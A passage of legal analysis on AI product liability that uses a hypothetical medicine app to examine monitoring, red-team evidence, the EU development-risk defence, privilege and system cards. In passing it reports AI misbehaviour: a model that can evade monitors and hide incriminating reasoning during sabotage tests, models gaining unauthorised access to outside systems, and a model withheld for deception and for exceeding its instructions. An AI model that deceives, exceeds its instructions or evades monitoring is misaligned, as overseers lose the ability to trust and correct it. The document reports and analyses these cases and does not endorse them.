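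The developer should test the complete app, including its filters, memory and hidden instructions, on conversations as long and messy as real ones. If it has no users yet, it can start from public conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. This difference matters for outside evaluators because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally cannot get private conversations.

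Monitoring after release can cover far more conversations than tests before release can. If the developer checked all 2 million medicine conversations in a month and a reliable scorer found no dangerous answers, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers would fall to 1.5 in a million, or three a month. But a scorer that wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe conversations would produce 2,000 false alarms for people to review.

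Users' reactions can help reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find such failures from how users respond. This would work less well for the medicine app, because a user who trusts a dangerous answer may thank the app and close it. The developer would need to check the app's answers directly for dangerous advice and follow up reports of injury.

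Monitoring also creates a record of what the developer knew and when. If the developer found the problem in April and fixed it with an update in May, the record would support its account of the version that answered in June. But the record might become the claimant's strongest evidence if the developer knew about the problem in April and left the app unchanged.

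## Using red-team reports, and arguing that the defect could not have been found

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for ways to make the app fail, and each attempt can build on the last, whereas an evaluation uses a fixed set of questions. Suppose the developer of the medicine app hired two outside red teams before the March release, in addition to running its 3,000 tests. If either team got the app to recommend a dangerous dose, the developer can no longer deny that such a failure exists, but the failure may exist even if neither team found it.

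### What a finding or a clean report proves

A red-team finding is most convincing when a second person repeats it on the same version of the app. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the likelihood ratio for a repeated finding as 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm. If testers would wrongly report a dangerous answer for 2% of apps that could never give one, the ratio is 50 to 1. A search that finds no dangerous answers hardly changes the odds that the app could ever give one, because an app that gives them very rarely would usually pass too.

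However, a red-team finding does not prove a defect. Skilled testers can get almost any language model to fail at something, so a court also needs to know how serious the failure was and how often ordinary users would encounter it. Red-teaming is a poor way to measure frequency because testers look for unusual conversations. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede automated, quantitative tests.

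A developer whose red-team testers made 5,000 attempts without getting a dangerous answer cannot validly use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 0.06%, because the attempts were not a random sample of conversations and each one depended on those before it. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages the testers sent. A second trial requires starting again with different people who have not seen the first team's notes.

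The value of a red-team campaign that finds no failures depends on how often the same testers would find one in a defective app and how often they would find one in an acceptably safe app. The first and last rows below use Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Campaign | Chance of a finding if the app is defective | Chance of a finding if the app is acceptably safe | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety if the report is clean |
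|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Rushed, with a narrow scope | 20% | 10% | 1.1 |
| So aggressive that it catches out almost any app | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |

Five independent repeats of the aggressive campaign, all clean, would give a ratio of 7.6, which is still lower than the ratio from one thorough campaign. A high success rate therefore does not show that a red team is good at telling safe apps from unsafe ones.

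The developer can estimate the first rate by giving the testers a version it knows to be unsafe, without telling them. If they miss the fault, their clean report on the real app is weak evidence of safety. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such versions but almost never report how often testers catch them.

### What a useful report records

| Entry | A question it could settle in the medicine case |
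|---|---|
| Scope | Did the developer ask for long conversations about heart medicines? |
| Hours and dates | Did the team have three weeks or two days? |
| People | Did the team include a pharmacist, and who paid for the work? |
| Access | Did the team test the finished app, with its filters and memory, or only the model? |
| Methods, in general terms | Did people write the messages, or did another model generate them? |
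| Findings | How serious was each failure, and how often did it recur when the team repeated the conversation? |
| Fixes | What did the developer change, and when? |
| Retests | Did anyone try new conversations on the repaired version, or only repeat the old ones? |

A court can usually judge how hard the red team tried from a general description of its methods. If an expert needs the exact messages, the court can restrict who sees them.

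As with evaluations, only new conversations can show whether a repair worked, so testers who have not read the red-team report should do the retest.

Counts can also mislead. Kaur describes a disclosure that Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but not the share of all answers that were harmful, and the second figure is closer to what users experience.

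### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Suppose the first team found 40 distinct failures in the medicine app and the second found 30, with 12 in common. Together they found 58 distinct failures (40 + 30 − 12).

The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 failures, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 30 findings are also 30% of the total:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

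That leaves 42 failures that neither team found. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, and the share of tagged fish in the next catch is roughly the share of the population they tagged.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared findings. A standard small-sample version of the formula gives about 97 failures, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129, so anywhere from 7 to 71 might remain.

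The calculation also assumes that the teams worked independently. Teams that take similar approaches tend to find the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. If both had used the same checklist and had 24 findings in common, the formula would estimate 50 failures in total. The teams would have found 46 of those, so only four would seem to remain, but the overlap would be larger because they had looked in the same places. Teams without a shared checklist also tend to find the same easy failures. If both stopped every conversation after 20 exchanges, the estimate would not account for failures that appear only after the 50th.

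The formula can also overestimate the total. If the developer told one team to test the system on heart medicines and the other to test it on children's medicines, the teams might share only three findings, and the formula would give a total of 400. A claimant who quoted that figure would be misusing the method.

The teams also need a rule for when two findings count as the same failure. Bad advice about doubling a tablet and bad advice about taking a second tablet early, for example, could count as one failure or two. Grouping findings loosely increases the overlap and makes the app look more thoroughly explored. The teams should agree on the rule before they compare findings, and keep the original conversations so that the other side's expert can regroup the findings.

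Even a good estimate doesn't measure how often the 42 missing failures occur or how serious they are, so it cannot show that the app is defective. It does suggest that more searching would have been worthwhile, since a third team as good as the first could expect to find about 17 of them.

### When the testers found the failure, and when they missed it

If the first team reported in February that the app gave dangerous doses late in long conversations, the report is evidence that the developer knew about the problem before release. In the United States, this could greatly increase damages. California, for example, allows punitive damages on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety.

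In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto, Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, of BakerHostetler, a law firm that represents companies, expect juries to hear a similar story about AI. Their *USA Trends and Developments* (2026) describes how claimants could use test data, internal debates and early drafts of safety wording to argue that the developer "chose speed to market over safety".

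To prove knowledge, a claimant needs more than the report. It also matters when the report arrived, who read it, how serious they thought the finding was and what they did next. A report that never left the contractor's files is much weaker evidence than one a senior manager discussed at the release meeting.

If a developer received a red-team finding on 10 February, changed the safeguards on 20 February and had new testers check them on 1 March, it has a good defence to a claim for punitive damages. It might still have to compensate the user if the repair did not work. A commentator quoted by eDiscovery Today (2026) expects companies with "robust, documented, iterative safety testing" to be in a materially better position than those without it.

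The EU's directive provides only for compensation, but the February report would still matter in Europe. A defendant would find it very hard to argue that nobody could have discovered a failure that a contractor had already found.

If both teams missed the failure, the developer can cite their reports to argue that it was undiscoverable, but the reports are only modest evidence of that. In the worked example, the teams found an estimated 40% and 30% of the failures. Both would miss an average discoverable failure 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and an undiscoverable one every time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of undiscoverability is only about 2.4. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how red teams should look for failures that emerge only in rare situations. That difficulty may excuse the testers, but it does not prove that nobody could have found the failure.

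### The development-risk defence

Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's directive, the development-risk defence, releases the developer from liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The defence applies when the court has already found or presumed a defect, so it does not rebut the presumption that the app was defective. The developer has to prove every part of the defence.

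Proving that a defect could not have been found is especially difficult when the court has only presumed that the defect exists. If the presumption arose because the developer withheld records, nobody may have identified what was wrong with the app, and the developer would have to prove that an unidentified fault could not have been found. The developer may have to propose a specific fault itself, which could help the claimant.

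The main authority is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, which concerned the same defence in the old directive. British law asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for carelessness. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the rule, but it also explained what the defence requires:

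- The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, whatever the usual practice in the industry.
- The producer's actual knowledge does not matter, because the law presumes that it was informed.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

The developer of the medicine app therefore cannot succeed by showing that all its competitors tested only short conversations. It also cannot benefit from deciding not to hire a red team.

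The accessibility condition helps the developer slightly more. The court's Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, argued that a European producer could be expected to know about research in a widely circulated English-language journal, but not about similar work by a scholar in Manchuria published only in a local journal in Chinese. Most AI research, however, is free to read online in English soon after its authors finish it. A developer could more plausibly call a competitor's unpublished test results inaccessible. It might also argue that there is too much research for anyone to read, but that is unlikely to succeed given the court's second point.

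The new directive also extends the relevant period, referring to knowledge at the time of release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The developer could argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. A court is more likely to look at the whole period, since the safety test in Article 7 also covers an updatable product until the manufacturer loses control of it. On that reading, a paper published in May 2027 could defeat the defence for an answer the app gave in June.

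### Published research on similar failures

Suppose researchers had described the general problem but nobody had reported this particular failure. Before the app's release, OpenAI had acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Jamil and Schmitt had found more unsafe medication answers after the first turn. The developer would reply that neither source showed that its own app would double this patient's dose.

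European courts have faced similar arguments about other products. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags were. The English High Court rejected the defence because the producers already knew of the risk.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2009, in a case about car airbags that had inflated when they should not have. It held that the defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, not the specific fault in the claimant's car. In 1995 the same court had refused to apply the defence to the mineral water bottle with the tiny crack, because the danger of such bottles was well known.

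An Amsterdam court accepted the defence in 1999, in the case of a patient who had caught HIV from donated blood. The court found the blood defective. The risk was known, but the available tests could not detect such a recent infection. A developer would rely on this decision, although the German and English decisions, which went the other way, carry more weight because a supreme court decided the German case and the English judge examined the question at unusual length.

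None of these cases settles how general a known risk can be and still defeat the defence. If knowing that language models make mistakes were enough, no AI developer could use the defence, and the legislators could have excluded AI from it. But almost every developer could use it if the research had to describe the exact conversation. A sensible middle test is whether a competent tester could have learned from published work where to look, and could then have found the failure with the methods of the time.

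The medicine app would probably fail that test. The research pointed to long conversations about medicines, which any tester could have held. The result might differ for emergent behaviour that followed an unrelated update. Researchers have shown that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but a tester would not know from that finding which of countless behaviours to check. Even then, a German court could say that the developer knew the general risk of its design.

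A developer might also argue that the failure was too rare to find. Kaur's calculation appears to support this, but it concerns proving that a failure is absent, which is much harder than finding one that exists. If a type of harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 answers, a clean test of 100,000 questions cannot double the odds that a model's rate is half that high. But if a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, 100,000 independent tests have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If the same rate applied to conversations, the app's 2 million medicine conversations a month would also produce about 20 such failures for the developer to notice.

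The objective test does not mention cost, so a claimant can argue that expensive tests count too. A court might hesitate to accept this if the only way to find the failure was to run millions of conversations and have doctors read them all. But the developer would first have to explain why better-chosen questions could not have found it with less testing.

### The other Article 11 defences and national opt-outs

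Article 11(1)(c) contains a separate defence for defects that arose after release. The developer only has to show that it is "probable" that the defect did not exist at release or came into being later, which is an easier standard than proving that a defect was undiscoverable. Article 11(2), however, removes this defence where the cause lies within the manufacturer's control and is one of the following:

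- a related service, such as an online drug database built into the app
- software, including updates and upgrades
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

The developer would therefore be liable if an update in June weakened the medicine app's safeguards, and might be liable for failing to release an update after learning of the problem in April. The defence could still help if malware on the user's phone had altered the app, unless a missing security update had let the malware in. Article 11(2) does not restrict the development-risk defence, so a developer may still argue that nobody could have discovered a defect in an update.

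The supplier of a defective component is not liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. A company that supplied the app's model might use this defence if the app's maker had instructed the model never to refuse a question. A manufacturer is also not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but few laws require an app to do anything dangerous.

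Countries differ in whether they allow the development-risk defence. Under Article 18, member states may keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products from the human body. An exclusion for medicines might not cover an app that gives advice about them.

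Member states can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific categories of product, and each exclusion must serve the public interest and be proportionate to its aim. They must notify the Commission of a proposed measure and then wait up to six months for its opinion. A developer could therefore win in one country with evidence that the defect could not have been found, while the same evidence would be irrelevant in another. Both sides should check the notified exclusions before paying experts to review the research.

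### How a developer could influence the result

The easiest way to get a favourable red-team report is to limit the scope. A developer that suspects a weakness in long conversations can ask for a review of "typical medicine questions" and receive an honest report that covers none of the dangerous ones. The contract and the messages about scope may therefore be more informative than the report's conclusions.

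Short deadlines have a similar effect. A team with two days will test for the obvious problems, and the developer can then truthfully say that independent experts tested the app.

Testers who depend on the developer for future work may also choose gentler methods or describe serious failures as minor. This can happen without dishonesty if the developer rehires the teams whose reports cause the least trouble. A claimant should ask which other teams the developer hired or considered, and whether any of them lost work after an unfavourable report.

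Fixing the plan in advance helps here, as it does with evaluations. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies check whether a test could support the claim it is meant to support. It would also help to pay testers the full fee whatever the result, and to let them publish the report or keep their own copy, because a developer has less influence over findings it cannot prevent others from seeing.

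If a friendly team with a narrow scope and two days still found dangerous advice about doses, however, the claimant has particularly good evidence.

### Legal privilege and disputes over disclosure

A developer might ask its lawyers to commission the red team to keep the findings confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a claimant who cannot read a lawyer's memo can still ask an engineer under oath what the app did. Routine product testing also does not become legal advice just because a lawyer received a copy of the results.

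Privilege also makes a favourable report harder to use. A party that discloses part of its privileged material to gain an advantage in a lawsuit may lose protection for the rest of its material on that subject. If the medicine app's developer relied on the second team's clean report, it might have to hand over the first team's unfavourable one.

Article 9 of the European Union's directive does not mention legal privilege, so whether a developer in Europe can withhold a report as privileged will probably depend on national law. A developer that wrongly claims privilege and refuses to disclose a report risks the presumption of defect that applies when evidence is withheld.

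In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on 23 October 2025 that Meta could not claim privilege over four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 about its research on teenagers and social media. The documents described advice from Meta's lawyers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research because it could create liability. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct.

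Williams found only probable cause, and did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta was already facing related lawsuits when it received the advice, which was important to the ruling. Williams rejected the argument that Meta had waived privilege by publicly denying that it buried research, because Meta had not made those statements to gain an advantage in litigation.

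A federal judge in California was more protective, holding in January 2026 that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In July, the District of Columbia's appeals court refused to overturn the order by Williams because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. That is a demanding standard for early intervention, so the refusal does not mean that the appeals court agreed with her reasoning.

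In the Californian litigation, a federal judge later ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The claimants' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. If a developer labels every red-team report as privileged, judges may stop trusting the label, even on documents that deserve protection.

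Courts have not yet settled how much of an AI developer's safety testing injured users may see. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including claims over suicides. The claimants who asked for the lawsuits to be brought together allege that the company released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. The order of 3 February 2026 barred motions about disclosure until a new judge took over. Commentary in the National Law Review predicts that the claimants will seek red-teaming records, internal safety evaluations and documents about known risks.

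Judges have already ordered OpenAI to disclose other kinds of records. In lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal judge refused to keep the relevant ChatGPT conversations confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in copyright litigation found that the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared. Neither ruling decides whether red-team reports are privileged, but the second shows the risk for a developer that plans to answer questions about its testing through a single witness.

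The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to produce all documents about the testing in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in July 2026, and about the safety measures for that testing. OpenAI must list anything it withholds as privileged, with the author, recipients and reason. It must also name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents. A claimant in the medicine case could make a similar but narrower request, since a tester who was refused another week to try longer conversations may have complained in an email that no lawyer saw.

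## Relying on system cards and other published safety reports

Anyone can read what the developer has published, even while the parties argue over access to red-team reports. The main document is usually the system card, which is released with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The medicine app's developer will want to show the court the good results in the card, while the claimant will look for any acknowledged weakness.

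### What a system card contains

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, opens with seven points about the model's safety. It then has a few general paragraphs on training, a description of the company's controls on internal use, and long sections of test results. The tests cover harmful requests, users under 18, images and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. In one test, attackers hid instructions in outside material, such as a web page, to take control of the model. Average resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 0.2% of attacks still succeeded.

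Each percentage in a system card summarises an evaluation log, and staff decide which totals to publish and how to describe them. Once the log is in evidence, the card adds no further proof of the test results. A figure that nobody can trace to a log deserves little weight.

A system card may also cover only part of the product. If the medicine app runs on another company's model, that company's card will not cover the app's filters, memory or hidden instructions.

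### Who offers the card in an American court

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. American courts generally exclude it, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. If the developer offers its own system card to prove that the app passed 3,000 tests, the card is hearsay. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the same card is not hearsay when the claimant offers it against the developer, because it is then an opposing party's statement.

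If the claimant quotes one damaging sentence from a system card, Rule 106 lets the developer introduce any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time, even over a hearsay objection. A supplier's card does not count as the app maker's own statement unless the app maker adopted it, perhaps by quoting it in advertisements.

The developer might use the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). It covers records that a business regularly makes, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone who knew about it. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the record is untrustworthy. An evaluation log fits these conditions fairly well, but a system card fits them less well because staff write it afterwards, select the results and know that customers will read it.

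The Supreme Court limited the exception in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A train driver had given the railroad a statement two days after a collision and died before the trial. The court refused to admit the statement as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. A card published at the app's release is much less tied to litigation than either the driver's statement or a report the developer wrote about the overdose after receiving the complaint.

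The simplest solution is for the developer to call the engineer who ran the tests as a witness and to produce the test logs. The developer can also offer the system card for a purpose other than proving the test results, such as showing what it told users about the risks.

### Free evaluation in continental courts

Courts in Germany and much of continental Europe have no general hearsay rule. Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the judge weighs all the evidence freely and must give reasons for the conclusion. The judge can therefore consider a system card whichever side offers it.

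That does not make the developer's good results convincing, because under section 416 a signed private document proves that the signatory made the statements in it, but not that they are true. If the claimant disputes the results, a German judge would probably treat the card as the developer's own account and ask for the logs or appoint an expert. An admission in the card would carry more weight, because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The practical result is close to the American one, though a German judge weighs the card instead of excluding it.

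### Reports required by law or code

State law now determines some of what developers of the most powerful models must publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The law puts the heaviest duties on those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims.

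In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A few samples will not reveal a rare failure, but they let a reader see what the test was like, which most public system cards do not.

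| Document | Main audience | Risks it must cover | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system card | The public | Whatever the developer chooses | Depends on general law, such as consumer protection |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public, with redactions | Catastrophic | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act documents | The public and New York State | Catastrophic | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
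| Code of Practice model report | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Systemic, meaning large-scale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The risks in the third column do not include the harm in the medicine case. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One patient's overdose falls far below that threshold, and 2,000 separate overdoses would too, because each is its own incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A developer could comply with all these rules without publishing anything about heart medicine.

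The legal reports can still help a claimant find evidence. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a report must keep the redacted information for five years. The EU Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Finding out who held each role shows a claimant whom to question.

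### Whether penalties make the reports more credible

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety framework. Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty, as TensorFeed notes in its summary of the law. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. The European maximum is a much stronger deterrent, and the European Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

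Penalties for false statements make developers less likely to invent results, but the main worry is selective reporting. In the illustrative figures for the medicine app, the selective developer could get a clean report for a defective app 60% of the time without writing anything false. A ban on false statements would leave that figure almost unchanged unless regulators also treated selective omission as misleading. California's protection for employees who report safety concerns may help more, because employees know which tests the developer left out.

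A court should therefore give a legally required report somewhat more weight than a voluntary system card, but only on the subjects the law covers. If the law requires a section on biological weapons, for example, a statement about medicines elsewhere in the same report should get no more weight than it would in a voluntary card.

### What published reports leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score in the third edition, published in December 2025, was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models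 after release. Information about use and effects is the most needed in the medicine case.

Finished products may have less documentation than the models inside them. The 2025 AI Agent Index, another academic survey, examined 30 AI agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. Without such a number, a developer can describe almost any test result as acceptable after seeing it.

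A low transparency score means that readers cannot assume the developer tested for a risk and found nothing just because its reports don't mention that risk. The score does not show that the product is dangerous.

### How the text and the tested version can change

Developers can revise a card after publication. Six days after release, OpenAI rewrote parts of the GPT-6 Astra card's alignment section and removed a chart that compared models, saying this would reduce confusion. Later that month, it updated some of its alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix. OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from those it published at launch.

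Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and listed corrections two days later. Some were trivial, such as American spelling, but others could matter in court, such as corrections to several charts that had named the wrong model. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company also revised its description of one safeguard and removed a footnote about how models had behaved with an earlier version of it, because that information was no longer relevant. The footnote would be relevant to anyone harmed while the earlier version was in use.

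Both companies listed their changes, and nothing suggests either was hiding a problem. But a developer that kept no such list could improve its card after an accident without disclosing the change. Each side should save a dated copy of the card as it stood on the day of the incident, and ask for the drafts.

One card can also cover products with different safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the general release, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a good result for one form may be weak evidence about the other.

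The developer controls nearly everything about a system card, including the choice of tests, the wording, the comparisons and the date, and it rarely publishes the raw data. The favourable parts of a card prove the least because they are among the easiest evidence in the medicine case to shape.

### When a card discloses the risk that occurred

A candid system card can be used as evidence against the developer that published it. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. If a similar model secretly damaged a customer's files, the customer would quote that passage to show that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI would answer that the findings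 came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

Suppose the medicine app's system card had included the sentence "Safeguards may be less reliable in very long conversations." Like a red-team finding, that sentence would help the claimant prove that the developer knew of the risk, and it would undermine any argument that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would be unlikely to help the developer as a warning, partly because few patients read system cards.

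General cautions in a system card can also weaken a defence that relies on clean test results. OpenAI's Astra card states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is scientifically sound, and any claimant facing such a defence could quote it.

Leaving the sentence out would be worse for the developer if the claimant later found the underlying test results, because the developer would appear to have hidden the problem from users. A developer that discloses a weakness should also record how it responded. Under Rule 407, American courts generally do not admit later safety improvements as proof of a defect, so describing a repair in the next system card carries less risk than many developers may fear. If the developer disputes that a safer design was feasible, the claimant can still use the repair to show that it was.

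### Safety cases

A system card reports results and leaves readers to decide what they prove. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the nuclear power and aviation industries already use them, and distinguishes them from company safety frameworks, which are policies for the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopted the idea in September 2026 as an "aspirational north star", but conceded that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process.

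A safety case for the medicine app might argue as follows:

1. The model gives a dangerous answer in one medicine conversation in 1,000.
2. The filter misses one dangerous answer in 100.
3. The two safeguards fail independently, so a dangerous answer reaches a user in one conversation in 100,000, or 20 times a month.

An opponent can see at once that the third step needs its own evidence. Suppose that in the 40,000 long conversations a month, the model fails once in 100 and the filter misses half of the dangerous answers. Then 200 dangerous answers a month would reach users from those conversations alone. If a system card listed the first two figures in separate sections, the need for evidence on the third step would be much harder to notice.

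However, people who already believe that a system is safe can write a safety case to confirm it. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. A 2009 official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

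OpenAI's plans concern the training of its most advanced models, and the worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concerns weapons of mass destruction and models that deceive their makers. The developer of a health app would have to write its own argument that the app is safe. If it did so before release and published the assumptions, the court would have a much better account of why the developer thought the app was safe, and the claimant would have a list of assumptions to challenge.

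### Compliance with standards

A developer may also argue that it followed a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviewed 107 American cases that discussed industry standards. Complying with a standard was almost never conclusive, and failing to comply was rarely enough by itself to make the defendant liable.

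The cases are not a representative sample. Hurwitz and Lu used ChatGPT to look for patterns in them and write a first draft of the analysis. One footnote appears to merge the names of two separate cases, so lawyers should check the citations. But the main conclusion matches the *Restatement*, under which compliance with a safety regulation counts in a manufacturer's favour but does not rule out a defect.

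States differ widely in how they treat a manufacturer's compliance with standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's supreme court excluded evidence of compliance with industry standards from a design-defect case, reasoning that it "does not prove any characteristic of the product". Michigan law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met certain government standards. Texas has a similar presumption, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) its supreme court let the claimant try to rebut it by showing that one of the standards was inadequate to protect the public.

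The Pennsylvania court's reasoning applies especially strongly to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how a company should manage risks but doesn't limit how often an app may give a dangerous answer. A certificate shows that the developer had a process, and a claimant could reply that the process never considered long conversations. Technical test standards would be more useful, but Hurwitz and Lu note that much of this work still exists only in "quasi-standard forms" such as system cards and red-team reports.

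A standard's publication date also affects what it can prove. Courts in the survey doubted that a standard published in 1975 could prove what an industry knew in 1974, but one court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. If a standard for long medical conversations appeared in 2028, the user in the medicine case could try using it to argue that the 2027 app could have been designed more safely.

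A developer must also have done what it says it did. In one case, a court let an expert testify that a company had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it. In the EU, too, meeting a standard can help the developer deny that it breached a safety requirement, but it does not settle whether the app was defective.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a company's own threshold

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The release had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Observers had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly in working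 without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI therefore probably gave something up by withholding it.

The decision raises the question of whether a company's own safety standard becomes evidence of the safety the public may expect. If OpenAI later released a model that deceived users as often as GPT-6.1 Astra had in the same tests, an injured user would have a strong argument that the company had itself judged that level of deception unacceptable. American courts already treat internal policies as relevant but not decisive, and a company's departure from its own safety practice can count against it.

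A manufacturer's ambitions can differ from the public's expectations, though. If every internal target became the legal minimum, the most cautious companies would face the strictest liability, and lawyers would sensibly advise companies to set low targets or write none down. This concern is close to Geistfeld's objection to a "perfection tax". A court can avoid the problem by asking whether the company published its threshold. A published promise helps shape what people expect from the product, whereas an internal target mostly shows what the company thought feasible.

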